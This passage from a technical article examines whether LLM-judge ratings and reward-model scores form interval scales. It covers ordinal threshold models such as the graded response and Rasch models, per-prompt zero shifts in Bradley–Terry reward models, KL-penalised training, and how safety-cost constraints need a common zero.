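| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% | no |
| Mean, rounded to a label | 85.2% | 75.0% | yes |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% | yes |
| Probability of superiority | 87.8% | 78.9% | no |

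The mean does better than the mode mainly because it breaks ties, so its lead is not evidence that the scale's steps are equal. The modes were tied in 17% of GPT-4o's pairs, and in those pairs the mean picked the right answer 72% of the time, compared with the 50% credited for a tie. That adds 0.17 × 22 ≈ 3.7 percentage points, almost all of the mean's 4-point lead. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

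The last row of the table supports this. The *probability of superiority* is the chance that a label sampled for one answer is higher than a label sampled for the other, minus the chance that it is lower. It is nearly as accurate as the mean, though it uses only the order of the labels. In the example above, X's label is higher with probability 0.435 and lower with probability 0.33, so the measure favours X whatever numbers replace the labels, provided they keep the same order.

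Wang and colleagues also found that asking for written reasoning before the rating narrows the judge's distribution. For GPT-4o's separate ratings on RewardBench, the typical standard deviation fell from about 0.8 of a label to 0.3. The mean then moved close to the mode and often became less accurate, so a narrow distribution doesn't show that a rating is right.

### Ratings against direct comparisons

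Another test is whether the answer with the higher rating also wins when the judge compares the two answers directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B's ratings from 1 to 5 conflicted with its direct comparisons in 23.3% of pairs. A conflict was any disagreement between the two methods, including pairs where the ratings were equal but the comparison had a clear winner. A finer scale and probability-weighted scores reduced the rate to 14.9%, which is consistent with ties having caused many of the conflicts.

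Conflicts between a judge's single ratings and its verdicts can't show whether the steps on its rating scale are equal, because changing the labels while keeping their order would leave the same conflicts. Once ratings are averaged, unequal steps can reverse the order of two averages. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) averages two ratings of each answer before comparing them with the verdict. The researchers still found widespread inconsistency, which they blame on a poorly calibrated internal scale. With only two ratings per answer, random variation could explain some of the inconsistency.

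### Evidence about the steps themselves

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether an LLM judge's quality labels from 1 to 10 are equally spaced, though several experiments come close. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge and one person rated 20 pairs of programs, each pairing a decompiler's output with a version cleaned up by a language model. The judge and the person mostly ranked them alike, but the judge's average gap between the two versions was 2.8 times the person's. The judge's scale could have uneven steps, but the judge could equally be giving more points for the same difference everywhere on the scale. The averages can't distinguish these explanations, because plotting the judge's against the person's gives only two points, one per version, and a straight line passes through any two points.

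More points would help. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 ways of adjusting a judge's ratings to match human ones, and 14 significantly reduced the error on new items. The typical rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494, so the improvement came from correcting how the judge used its scale, not how it ordered the items. Some of the methods fit a straight line, which can correct only the zero and the unit, while others fit a curve. If a curve reliably beats a line on new items, the judge's steps are uneven relative to the human raters' steps, which may themselves be uneven.

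*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the points on a judge's scale are evenly spaced. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rated 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hate speech, most with five possible answers. A statistical model then estimated the thresholds between neighbouring answers. The thresholds were in order on four of the questions, but followed no overall order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, which happens when the judges seldom use some of the middle answers. A higher answer can still indicate a more hateful comment in such a case, but treating the five answers as evenly spaced is hard to defend. The nine models still agreed well on the violence question (0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement), so agreement between judges is not evidence of equal spacing.

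### Checks for one's own judge

- Rate at least 100 answers ten times each, with the same prompt and temperature as in normal use. Calculate the variance between runs for each answer.
- Plot the labels. Note which ones the judge never uses and how many answers share its most common label.
- Have people mark a sample that covers the whole range of quality. The average difference estimates severity. Then fit a line and a non-decreasing curve from the judge's ratings to the human marks, and see which predicts better on answers left out of the fit.
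- Add a constant to every label in the prompt, subtract it from the results, and check whether the answers keep their order.
- Take pairs of answers with neighbouring ratings, such as 5 and 6 or 8 and 9, and have the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the steps are equal, the higher-rated answer should win about equally often at every step.
- Record whether each score is a sampled label, a mode or a weighted mean, and whether the judge wrote its reasoning first. Repeat the comparison of systems using the probability of superiority, and treat the result as dependent on spacing if the winner changes.

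## Fitting a model that treats ratings as ordered categories

When the steps on a judge's scale look uneven, an evaluator can estimate their sizes with a *threshold model* instead of assuming they are equal. In such a model, the judge forms a continuous impression of each answer and reports the label of the band that impression falls in. Liddell and Kruschke recommend this kind of model for survey answers, and several groups fitted such models to LLM judges in 2026.

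### From an impression to a label

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* derives the *graded response model*, which dates from 1969, in a few steps. The judge's impression of an answer is

Z = θ + ε,

where θ is the answer's latent quality and ε is random noise. The judge has thresholds t_2 < t_3 < … < t_K, and writes a label of at least k when Z reaches t_k. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, then

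P(label at least k) = σ(a(θ − t_k)).

The number a is the *discrimination*. A large a means little noise, so the probability of a rating of at least k rises steeply as quality passes the threshold. The probability of a rating of exactly k is P(at least k) − P(at least k + 1).

Suppose a judge with five labels has thresholds at 2, 3, 4 and 8, and a = 1. An answer of quality 5 gets a 4 or better with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and a 5 with probability σ(−3) = 0.05, so it gets exactly a 4 with probability 0.68. If the noise is normal instead, the cumulative normal distribution Φ replaces σ, and the model is called *ordered probit*.

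The *many-facet Rasch model* works with neighbouring labels. If p_k is the probability of label k, then

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

As before, θ is quality. The difficulty of the item is δ, which is high, for instance, for a marking criterion on which high labels are hard to get. The judge's severity is α, and τ_k is the threshold between labels k − 1 and k. Raising a judge's severity by 1 multiplies its odds of writing a 4 rather than a 3 by 0.37, and the same factor applies to every other pair of neighbouring labels. The formula doesn't force the thresholds to increase with k, so Sachdeva and Boudol could find them out of order. The graded response model keeps the thresholds in order by construction. It also allows each judge its own discrimination, whereas the Rasch model gives all judges the same one.

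In all these models the labels only name the bands in order. Squaring them would change no estimate.

### Two systems on an uneven scale

Take the thresholds 2, 3, 4 and 8 again. The band for a 4 is four units wide, while those for a 2 and a 3 are one unit wide. The judge's impressions of a steady system's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. For an erratic system the mean is 5.6 and the standard deviation is 3. (These spreads combine differences between answers with the judge's own noise.)

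| | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| P(label 1) | 0.001 | 0.115 |
| P(label 2) | 0.021 | 0.078 |
| P(label 3) | 0.136 | 0.104 |
| P(label 4) | 0.840 | 0.491 |
| P(label 5) | 0.001 | 0.212 |
| Mean label | 3.82 | 3.61 |
| Latent mean | 5.0 | 5.6 |

The steady system has the higher mean label but the lower latent mean. The two means rank the systems differently because the thresholds are unevenly spaced. With thresholds at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean labels would be 3.00 for the steady system and 3.25 for the erratic one, in the same order as the latent means. On the uneven scale, the erratic system's poor answers fall through several narrow bands, while most of its good ones stay in the wide band for a 4.

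An evaluator sees only the two histograms, but can recover the latent means from them if the latent distributions are normal, as the model assumes. For each threshold t_k, let z be the number for which Φ(z) equals the share of labels at or above t_k. A system with latent mean μ and standard deviation s has z = (μ − t_k)/s.

| Threshold | z, steady | z, erratic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 3 | 1.20 |
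| 3 or more | 2 | 0.87 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 0.53 |
| 5 | −3 | −0.80 |

The four pairs lie on a straight line with slope 1/3 and intercept 0.2. The slope is the steady system's standard deviation divided by the erratic system's, so the erratic system's is three times as large. The intercept is the difference in means divided by the erratic system's standard deviation, so the means differ by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 steady-system standard deviations. Two pairs are enough to determine the line, so the other two can be used to test the assumptions. A model that gives both systems the same standard deviation requires a slope of 1 and cannot fit these histograms.

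A real sample of a hundred ratings of the steady system would probably contain no 1s or 5s, which would leave the outer thresholds almost undetermined. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a study that fits a Rasch model to four-category test items, requires at least ten observations in every category.

### Fits to LLM judges

The study behind the derivation above fitted the graded response model to seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge ran at temperature 0 on an original prompt and on three copies with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. The model used one latent quality per answer across all four versions, but separate thresholds and discriminations for each version.

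They measured reliability as the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of an estimate, and accepted 0.7 or more. They also checked whether the latent quality of answers with the same label varied equally under all four prompts, and accepted a relative variation of up to 0.1. No judge met both standards on every criterion. Reliability was mostly above 0.8 for summaries of news articles, but no judge exceeded 0.53 when rating whether a line of dialogue was understandable. For images, reliability ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, but the relative variation between prompts reached 1.32. Replacing a three-point scale for naturalness of dialogue with a five-point one raised reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

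High reliability in this design means that a judge gives consistent ratings across the four prompts. If it overrates an answer under all four, the overrating becomes part of θ. The researchers also treat a large distance between a judge's distribution of θ and the human distribution as a possible sign of leniency. But they give θ the same standard normal prior in every fit, so a uniformly lenient judge would differ from people mainly in its thresholds. They chose not to compare thresholds because judges that use fewer labels have fewer thresholds, so the study doesn't show how evenly spaced the labels are.

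*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fits many-facet Rasch models separately to eight human raters and 17 open-weight judges, all rating the same 1,600 summaries. An index of how reliably the ratings distinguish summaries was 0.948 for the judges and 0.859 for the humans, but the two sets of latent qualities correlated at only 0.37. With only the seven largest judges and the three human experts, the rank correlation was 0.69. The judges agree closely with one another on something that only partly matches what people mean by quality, and a threshold model cannot detect this mismatch without human ratings.

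The models can also combine judges. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) fits a graded response model to five judges at once, which gives more influence to judges whose ratings track the shared latent quality. Using this model instead of the plain average of the five ratings raised the rank correlation with human ratings slightly, from 0.521 to 0.556 on summaries, from 0.672 to 0.705 on dialogue and from 0.416 to 0.426 on translations. Ahn then converts each latent quality back into an expected label, Σ k · P(label k), averaged over judges. The conversion does not change the ranking of single answers, because the expected label always rises with θ. But averaging the converted scores over a system's answers would again assume that the labels are evenly spaced.

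### The case against averaging on leaderboards

Researchers argued for ordinal models before LLM judges were common. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted ordered probit models to people's ratings of generated text to get realistic thresholds and amounts of variation. They then simulated 100 experiments for each design, each comparing two systems, and analysed the data with both an ordinal model and a linear model that treats labels as numbers. The ordinal model detected a real difference more often in every setting, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the linear model with 100. Since an ordered probit model had generated the data, the ordinal analysis had an advantage it may not have with real ratings.

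Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, object that leaderboards routinely treat ordered ratings as if the steps between them were equal. They argue that this systematically inverts estimated effects and that more data cannot correct the error. They propose a many-facet Rasch model for ratings and a Bradley–Terry model for comparisons, with each system having the same ability in both models.

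They cite Liddell and Kruschke for the inversions and do not demonstrate any in their own data. Their analysis of the MT-Bench benchmark concerns other faults. They estimate a preference for longer answers of 0.163 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268) and a preference for systems from the judge's own provider of 0.411, for which they report no interval. They describe the effect of an answer's position as confirmed, but their interval for it, −0.253 to 0.076, includes zero. Correcting for these effects changes the order of about one pair of systems in ten compared with an uncorrected Bradley–Terry model.

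In simulations of 30 systems, Katoch and colleagues find that their method usually recovers the true ranking from fewer comparisons than averaging does. This makes the claim about averaging plausible, and the example above shows how an inversion can happen, but it is unknown how many places on real leaderboards depend on averaging.

### What the ratings leave open

The probabilities in the graded response model stay the same if we replace θ with cθ + d, each threshold t with ct + d, and a with a/c, where c is positive. Ratings therefore cannot determine the zero or the unit of the latent scale. Analysts usually set both by assuming that latent quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the answers in the fit.

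The ratings leave much more undetermined if the noise can have a different shape. Let G be any strictly increasing function. The impression Z reaches t_k exactly when G(Z) reaches G(t_k), so a model with quality G(θ), impression G(Z) and thresholds G(t_k) gives every label the same probability as the original model. The noise around G(θ) now generally depends on θ, so the new model is no longer a graded response model, but both models fit any set of ratings equally well.

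In the example of the two systems, applying G(u) = −exp(−0.2u) to the latent scale makes a small step in quality near the lowest threshold count 3.3 times as much as one near the highest. The average impression is then −0.375 for the steady system and −0.391 for the erratic one, so the steady system is ahead. The fit put the erratic system ahead only because it assumed normal distributions on the original latent scale. Bond and Lang reverse happiness rankings in the same way.

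### Is the latent scale an interval scale?

Supporters of the Rasch model have a serious argument that θ is an interval scale. Sachdeva and Boudol describe the model's central commitment as *invariance*, which means that the instrument must work the same way whichever raters, items and objects are in the data. Under the model, replacing a lenient judge with a severe one subtracts the same amount from the log-odds for every answer, so the difference in θ between two answers does not depend on the judge. If quality and severity must combine by addition, and both take enough different values, stretching one part of the quality scale would break the additivity, so only the zero and the unit can be chosen freely. Additivity can fail, for example if a severe judge is harsh only on good answers. Supporters of the model then keep it and attribute the misfit to the items, the raters or the definition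 of the property.

The objection is that adding the terms is a choice. If X = exp(θ) and S_k = exp(δ + α + τ_k), the odds of label k against the one below it are X / S_k, and this multiplicative model makes exactly the same predictions. Answers with θ equal to 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced in θ, but their values of X are 1, 2.7 and 7.4. We cannot tell from the ratings whether equal steps in quality are equal steps in θ or in X, just as we cannot tell from pairwise comparisons whether they are equal steps in Bradley–Terry scores or in strengths. Michell's complaint about psychological tests also applies, since a good fit does not establish that quality comes in amounts at all.

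The unit also depends on how random the judge is. If a judge writes its label without reasoning first, sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds between any two labels by T. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore doubles every parameter in the Rasch model, so the differences in θ between answers double although the answers are the same. At temperature 0 the judge always writes the same label for the same answer, so repeated ratings reveal only the order of the answers. An interval scale allows a change of unit, so this does not refute the Rasch argument, but latent scores from different temperatures are not directly comparable.

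Some evidence on invariance between people and models comes from Sachdeva and Boudol, who fitted one Rasch scale to human ratings of hate speech and another to the ratings of nine LLMs. The comments fell in nearly the same order on both scales (rank correlation 0.916). The milder questions, about respect, attack and insult, also had similar spacing on both. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLM scale, so no change of zero and unit can make the spacing match at both ends. People and LLMs therefore do not share an interval scale, though each group might still have its own.

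When the Rasch model fits, equal steps in θ are equal steps in the log-odds of the judge's labels, and anyone can check this against further ratings. But treating them as equal steps in quality requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as the minutes an editor spends repairing each answer.

### Using a latent mean as a constraint

A fitted model makes the maximum entropy step unnecessary for questions about labels. It gives the erratic system a 0.70 probability of receiving a label of at least 4. Maximum entropy, starting from a uniform distribution and using only the mean label of 3.61, would give 0.59.

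The latent mean cannot replace the mean label in a constraint on label probabilities, because no fixed set of label values produces the latent mean for every system. For example, the impressions behind a rating of 4 average 5.28 for the steady system and 5.94 for the erratic one.

The fitted mean can be a constraint on the latent variable. As with reward scores, the mean alone is not enough. Adding the standard deviation gives a normal distribution, which the fit in this example already assumed, so the calculation yields nothing new. The constraint also depends on the choice of latent scale.

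A latent mean can be interpreted only relative to the reference points that set its zero and unit. If the steady system sets them, the erratic system has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 3. If the erratic system sets them, the steady system has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.33. When the reference is the whole pool of answers, as with the standard normal prior, adding weak answers to the pool raises the scores of all the others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object to psychometric models of AI systems partly because the estimated parameters depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks are in the data.

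Anchoring makes the reference explicit. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* fits a model to people's responses with the average item difficulty and the sum of the thresholds set to zero, then keeps the fitted difficulties and thresholds when scoring responses from language models. An evaluator could likewise keep a set of anchor answers, hold their latent qualities fixed, and place each new system relative to them. This works only if the judge still rates the anchors the same way, so the evaluator should have the judge rate them again with each new system.

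Anyone who publishes a latent mean should therefore say which answers or items set the zero and the unit. They should also give the thresholds, the system's latent standard deviation, the assumed noise distribution, the discrimination, and the judge's prompt and temperature. Without the thresholds and the latent standard deviation, a reader told that a system's latent mean is 0.6 cannot work out how often its answers would get a 4.

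## Checking what a reward score identifies and giving it a common zero

An average of reward-model scores, like a latent mean, needs reference points to set its zero. The problem is worse for reward models because pairwise training leaves a separate zero undetermined for every prompt.

### What comparisons can fix

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines what we could learn about a reward function from unlimited preference data, setting aside how well any learning algorithm uses the data. We can ask the same about the scores of three answers, A, B and C, to one prompt. Suppose A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 80%.

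Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds of a win, log(P / (1 − P)). A therefore leads B by 0.99, and B leads C by 1.39. The scores could be 2.38, 1.39 and 0, or all three could be 100 higher, so they are on a difference scale. The model also predicts that A beats C in 92% of comparisons. If A's actual win rate against C were well below that, the scores would not be on a difference scale.

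Now suppose we know only that the probability of a win is some increasing function F of the difference in scores. The comparisons then no longer fix the unit, because we could multiply every score by 10 and stretch F to match. From these three answers, we learn only that B's lead over C is larger than A's lead over B. A richer set of answers, with every size of gap between them, could fix everything about the scores except the zero and the unit, which would put them on an interval scale. If we know only which answer usually wins, the scale is ordinal.

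The assumed curve matters most for lopsided pairs. With the logistic curve, a 99% win rate implies a lead 4.6 times as large as a 73% win rate does. With a cumulative normal curve, which fits moderate win rates about equally well, the lead is 3.8 times as large.

The unit of a Bradley–Terry score depends on how noisy the judgements are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the quality score of a response as random, and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every score follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail) of fixed shape. The noise in a single score then has a standard deviation of 1.28 units. If more careful labellers halved the noise, one answer's lead of 1 unit over another would become a lead of 2, even though the answers had not changed.

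### A separate zero for every prompt

Comparisons can fix scores up to one shared constant only if they link all the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition that a chain of wins must lead from any item to any other. If no comparison links two groups of items, each group has its own constant.

Reward-model training pairs almost always consist of two responses to the same prompt, so nothing links a poem to an answer about tax law. For any function b of the prompt x, the scores

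r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x)

fit all the comparisons exactly as well as r(x, y) does. More comparisons of the same kind cannot determine b. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, examine what such a prompt shift does to common uses of the scores, which make up most of this table.

| Use of the scores | Effect of a prompt shift |
|---|---|
| Comparing two responses to one prompt | None |
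| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | None |
| Comparing two systems' means on the same prompts | Cancels |
| Keeping the best 30% of responses across prompts | Changes which responses stay |
| Accepting every response above one threshold | Changes which responses pass |
| Reporting one system's mean | Moves the mean by the average shift |

The third row requires the prompts to be the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided a set of prompts into four groups by length or topic and randomly assigned each of five systems to one group. They ranked the systems by mean reward under each of twenty such assignments. The ranking differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in zero to twelve of the twenty assignments, depending on the reward model. Shifts may not explain every change in order, since a system may really be better at some topics than others.

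### What a shift does to a constraint

Let w(x) be the share of prompts that are x, and let π_ref(y|x) be the starting distribution of responses to x. An analyst learns that some other system averages c on the same mix of prompts, and wants its distribution of responses, π(y|x). The constraint is

Σ_x w(x) Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) = c.

Minimising the relative entropy of π to π_ref, averaged over prompts, gives

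π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z_x(λ),

with the same λ for every prompt and a separate normaliser Z_x. If every score for prompt x rises by b(x), the extra factor exp(λ b(x)) cancels within that prompt, just as a change of zero cancels for a judge's labels. The mean score rises by the average shift, Σ w(x) b(x). If the analyst raises the target c by the same amount, λ and all the response probabilities stay as they were.

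Problems arise when the scores shift and the target does not, for example because the published average came from an earlier version of the reward model. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has two responses that score 0 and 1 and start with equal probability. A target of 0.731 gives λ = 1, and the better response to each prompt has probability 0.731. Adding 0.2 to both scores for the second prompt, while keeping the old target, lowers λ to 0.54 and the better response's probability to 0.631. If the shift is 5 instead, no distribution can meet the target, because even the worst responses average 2.5.

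### Training with a penalty on relative entropy

The same formula appears when engineers use a reward model to train a language model. In the last of the three steps that Lambert describes, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to raise the scores. The reward is only a proxy for what people want, so the optimiser also has to keep the language model close to where it started. The usual objective, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, present it, is the expected reward minus a penalty proportional to relative entropy, which machine-learning papers call the KL divergence. For one prompt, with β as the size of the penalty, the objective is

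E_π[r] − β D(π‖π_ref).

To find the maximum, define π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_x. Substituting this into the objective gives

E_π[r] − β D(π‖π_ref) = β log Z_x − β D(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is greatest when π equals π*. The ideal result of training is therefore the maximum entropy solution with λ = 1/β. The engineer chooses β and finds out the mean reward afterwards, whereas the analyst starts from the mean reward and solves for λ. (Real training reaches π* only approximately.)

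A prompt shift adds b(x) to this objective whatever π is, so it does not change the best π. A reward model with arbitrary zeros can therefore train a language model well, and its success in training is no evidence that its average across prompts is meaningful. The unit matters only relative to the penalty, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

### When the prompts are inferred too

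So far, the analyst has kept the mix of prompts fixed. Suppose they infer it as well, by finding the joint distribution of prompts and responses with the required mean:

p(x, y) = w(x) π_ref(y|x) exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z.

All prompts now share one normaliser, so the shift b(x) no longer cancels. It multiplies the weight of prompt x by exp(λ b(x)), so a suitable choice of b can produce any mix of prompts.

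In the example with two prompts and λ = 1, each prompt has probability 0.5 when the two responses to each score 0 and 1. Adding 5 to both scores for the second prompt raises that prompt's probability to e⁵ / (1 + e⁵) = 0.993. Within each prompt, the higher-scoring response still has probability 0.731.

Moving the target by the average shift does not help here. The target becomes 0.731 + 2.5 = 3.231, and solving for λ gives about 0.036. The second prompt then has probability 0.544, and the better response has probability only 0.509 within each prompt. The solution raises the mean score mainly by choosing the second prompt more often, so it hardly favours the better responses.

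An analyst can make this mistake without thinking about prompts, by pooling past scores from every prompt and using them as the starting distribution. The constraint can then change the mix of prompts behind the scores. Requiring each prompt to keep its known share w(x) prevents this and recovers the solution with a separate normaliser for each prompt.

### Measuring the gain over reference responses

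There is also an average that no prompt shift can change. For each prompt, subtract the mean score of responses from a reference system, then average over prompts:

G = Σ_x w(x) (E_π[r(x, y)] − E_ref[r(x, y)]).

Since b(x) appears in both expected values, it cancels. In the two-prompt example, with π_ref as the reference, G is 0.731 − 0.5 = 0.231 whether or not the second prompt's scores are 5 higher. Requiring the gain to be G is the same as requiring the mean score to be G plus the reference system's mean, so both constraints give the same distribution of responses, but the gain constraint can be set without knowing the zeros.

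The gain doesn't measure how good the reference responses are. If both systems answer one question equally well and another equally badly, the gain is zero on both questions. A reader also needs to know which reference system the evaluator used and with which settings. Both systems must have answered the same prompts in the same proportions.

Subtraction also leaves the unit dependent on noise. Suppose labellers prefer the better of two poems 60% of the time and the better of two arithmetic answers 90% of the time. The better response then leads by 0.41 for poems and 2.20 for arithmetic, so replacing the worse response with the better one adds more than five times as much to G for arithmetic. The larger increase may reflect a larger difference in quality, or only that people agree more about arithmetic.

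### Labels that set a zero

Other methods add information about single responses to the training data. A common one is to train the model to predict ratings. If h_j is the human rating of response j to a prompt and r_j its score, the squared-error loss for n responses splits into two parts. With e_j = r_j − h_j and average error ē,

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē².

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes only the second part, so training moves each prompt's mean score toward its mean rating. The scores then have the same zero and unit as the ratings, along with any unevenness in how the raters use their scale.

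Zhang and colleagues train both kinds of score together on a shared internal representation of the text, fitting one output to comparisons and others to ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They report that joint training improves both kinds of score, and that a 7-billion-parameter model beats a 70-billion-parameter baseline. The loss for the comparison output still does not penalise a prompt shift. One of their variants averages this output with the rating outputs, so the average also contains the arbitrary constant.

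#### Safe and unsafe

A method from 2023 uses a label with only two values. *Safe RLHF* (2023) treats language-model training as a problem with a reward to maximise and limits on one or more costs. Its cost model scores how harmful a response is. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the training loss, each pair contributes a Bradley–Terry term for which response is more harmful, and two further terms of the form

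−log σ(s · c(x, y)),

where c is the cost, and s is 1 if a person labelled the response unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. An unsafe response with a cost of 0.5 adds 0.47 to the loss. Subtracting 5 from its cost raises that to 4.5, so the prompt shift is no longer free.

The extra terms can also be read as comparisons. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) treats each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response to the same prompt. Giving that response a cost of 0 on every prompt makes costs comparable across prompts, assuming that a response on the border between safe and unsafe is equally harmful on every prompt.

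With a zero in place, the developers can put an expectation constraint on the cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the problem as maximising expected reward, minus the relative-entropy penalty, subject to

E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

If the limit binds, the solution is proportional to π_ref exp((r − λc)/β), where λ is large enough to bring the average cost down to τ. Shifts in the reward r that depend only on the prompt cancel as before. Such shifts in the cost would also cancel if λ were fixed, but λ depends on how the average cost compares with τ, which is an absolute number. If the measured average were 1 too low, training would stop reducing harm too early. The cost therefore needs a common zero, unlike the reward. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the original method adjusts λ during training along with the language model.

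Even with a sound zero, an average can meet the limit while individual responses are unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* describes this problem as "safety compensation", in which some responses make up for others. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1 and meets a limit of 0, although the tenth response is almost certainly unsafe. In a worse case, nine responses have a cost of 0.5 and one has a cost of −5, so the average is −0.05 and the system passes even though nine of its ten responses score as unsafe.

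Later methods have changed the constraint as well as the training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on expected cost with one that must hold with high probability, and sets the threshold at 0. That threshold is meaningful only if the cost model was trained with information that fixes the zero, which pairwise labels alone do not provide.

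#### Two standards and three grades

A single standard sets the zero, and two standards can set the unit too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response's score as normally distributed, with its own mean μ and standard deviation s. Preferences alone do not determine μ and s, but the paper proves that the probabilities of exceeding two known thresholds determine both. If a response exceeds a threshold of 0 with probability 0.84 and a threshold of 1 with probability 0.5, then μ/s = 1 and (μ − 1)/s = 0, so μ and s are both 1. The unit is the distance between the two standards, and someone has to decide that this distance is the same for every prompt.

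*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses the grades good, normal and bad. Its model gives each response a probability for every rating on a finite scale, and the grade determines which part of the scale should receive most of the probability. These grades can show that a response is acceptable, as well as that it beats another. However, the basic training objective is the probability that the chosen response's rating exceeds the rejected one's, which depends only on the order of the ratings, so averaging the ratings would again assume equal steps between them.

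#### Satisfied users

Labels can also come from ordinary conversations. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify how people reacted to the previous answer in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. In a first sample, about 82% of follow-up messages contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After mining the data for implicit approval and removing neutral cases, they had 186,000 answers, each labelled 1 (rejection), 2 (correction of an error), 3 (positive engagement) or 4 (explicit satisfaction).

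They trained the model to predict P(label > k) for k = 1, 2 and 3. This training doesn't require two responses to the same prompt, and shifting the scores for one prompt would make the predictions worse. Peng and colleagues point out that the training does not assume equal steps between the four labels. But the final score does assume equal steps, because it is the expected label.

Peng and colleagues report that their scores are much better than those of conventional reward models at predicting, across conversations, whether a user reacted well or badly. The zero therefore reflects users' reactions, which depend on more than quality. For example, people often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers found and fixed 572 labels that reflected such complaints. These were only about 0.3% of the data, but correcting them raised the share of test cases in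 which the smaller of their two models chose a justified refusal over a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%.

### What trained models do with their freedom

Shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, but a trained reward model still has a definite shift for each prompt. Because the model scores all prompts with the same weights, these shifts might follow a pattern.

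In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested this for three small reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instructions, mathematics and code, and had five language models answer each prompt 32 times. They then fitted a linear model to predict a language model's average reward on a prompt from a numerical summary of the prompt's text. The researchers note that the expected reward is "not identified under the Bradley-Terry model", but with one of the reward models, the predictions explained 46–59% of the variance on new prompts.

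They suggest two explanations, which they label as speculation. Training data usually contain many prompts with few responses each, and using one scale for all prompts may help a network generalise. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores on every prompt and so give the prompts a common reference point.

Reward scores can be predictable without measuring quality, since a shift that depended only on prompt length would be predictable too. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used their predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the best expected reward, allowing for cost, and this beat simpler rules. But choosing a model for a prompt uses only the differences between rewards on that prompt, so this result cannot show that scores on different prompts share a common zero.

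#### Poolwise

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the shifts carry information about quality. They pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and averaged the human ratings of those responses. In the main dataset, HelpSteer, people had rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4.

In one experiment, the researchers trained reward models that differed only in how they treated each prompt's mean rating. Each model learned from four rated responses to each of 5,239 prompts, using the squared-error loss that splits into an error within prompts and an error in the prompt's mean. One group trained on the correct means, another on means shuffled among prompts, and a third without the error in the prompt's mean. The researchers trained five models of each kind at two sizes, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and tested them on 1,123 other prompts. Pair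 accuracy is the share of response pairs within a prompt that a model ordered as the human ratings did.

| Mean ratings in training | 1.7B: rating of kept responses | 1.7B: pair accuracy | 0.6B: rating of kept responses | 0.6B: pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 0.753 | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| Shuffled | 3.234 | 0.747 | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| Left out | 3.226 | 0.761 | 3.202 | 0.742 |

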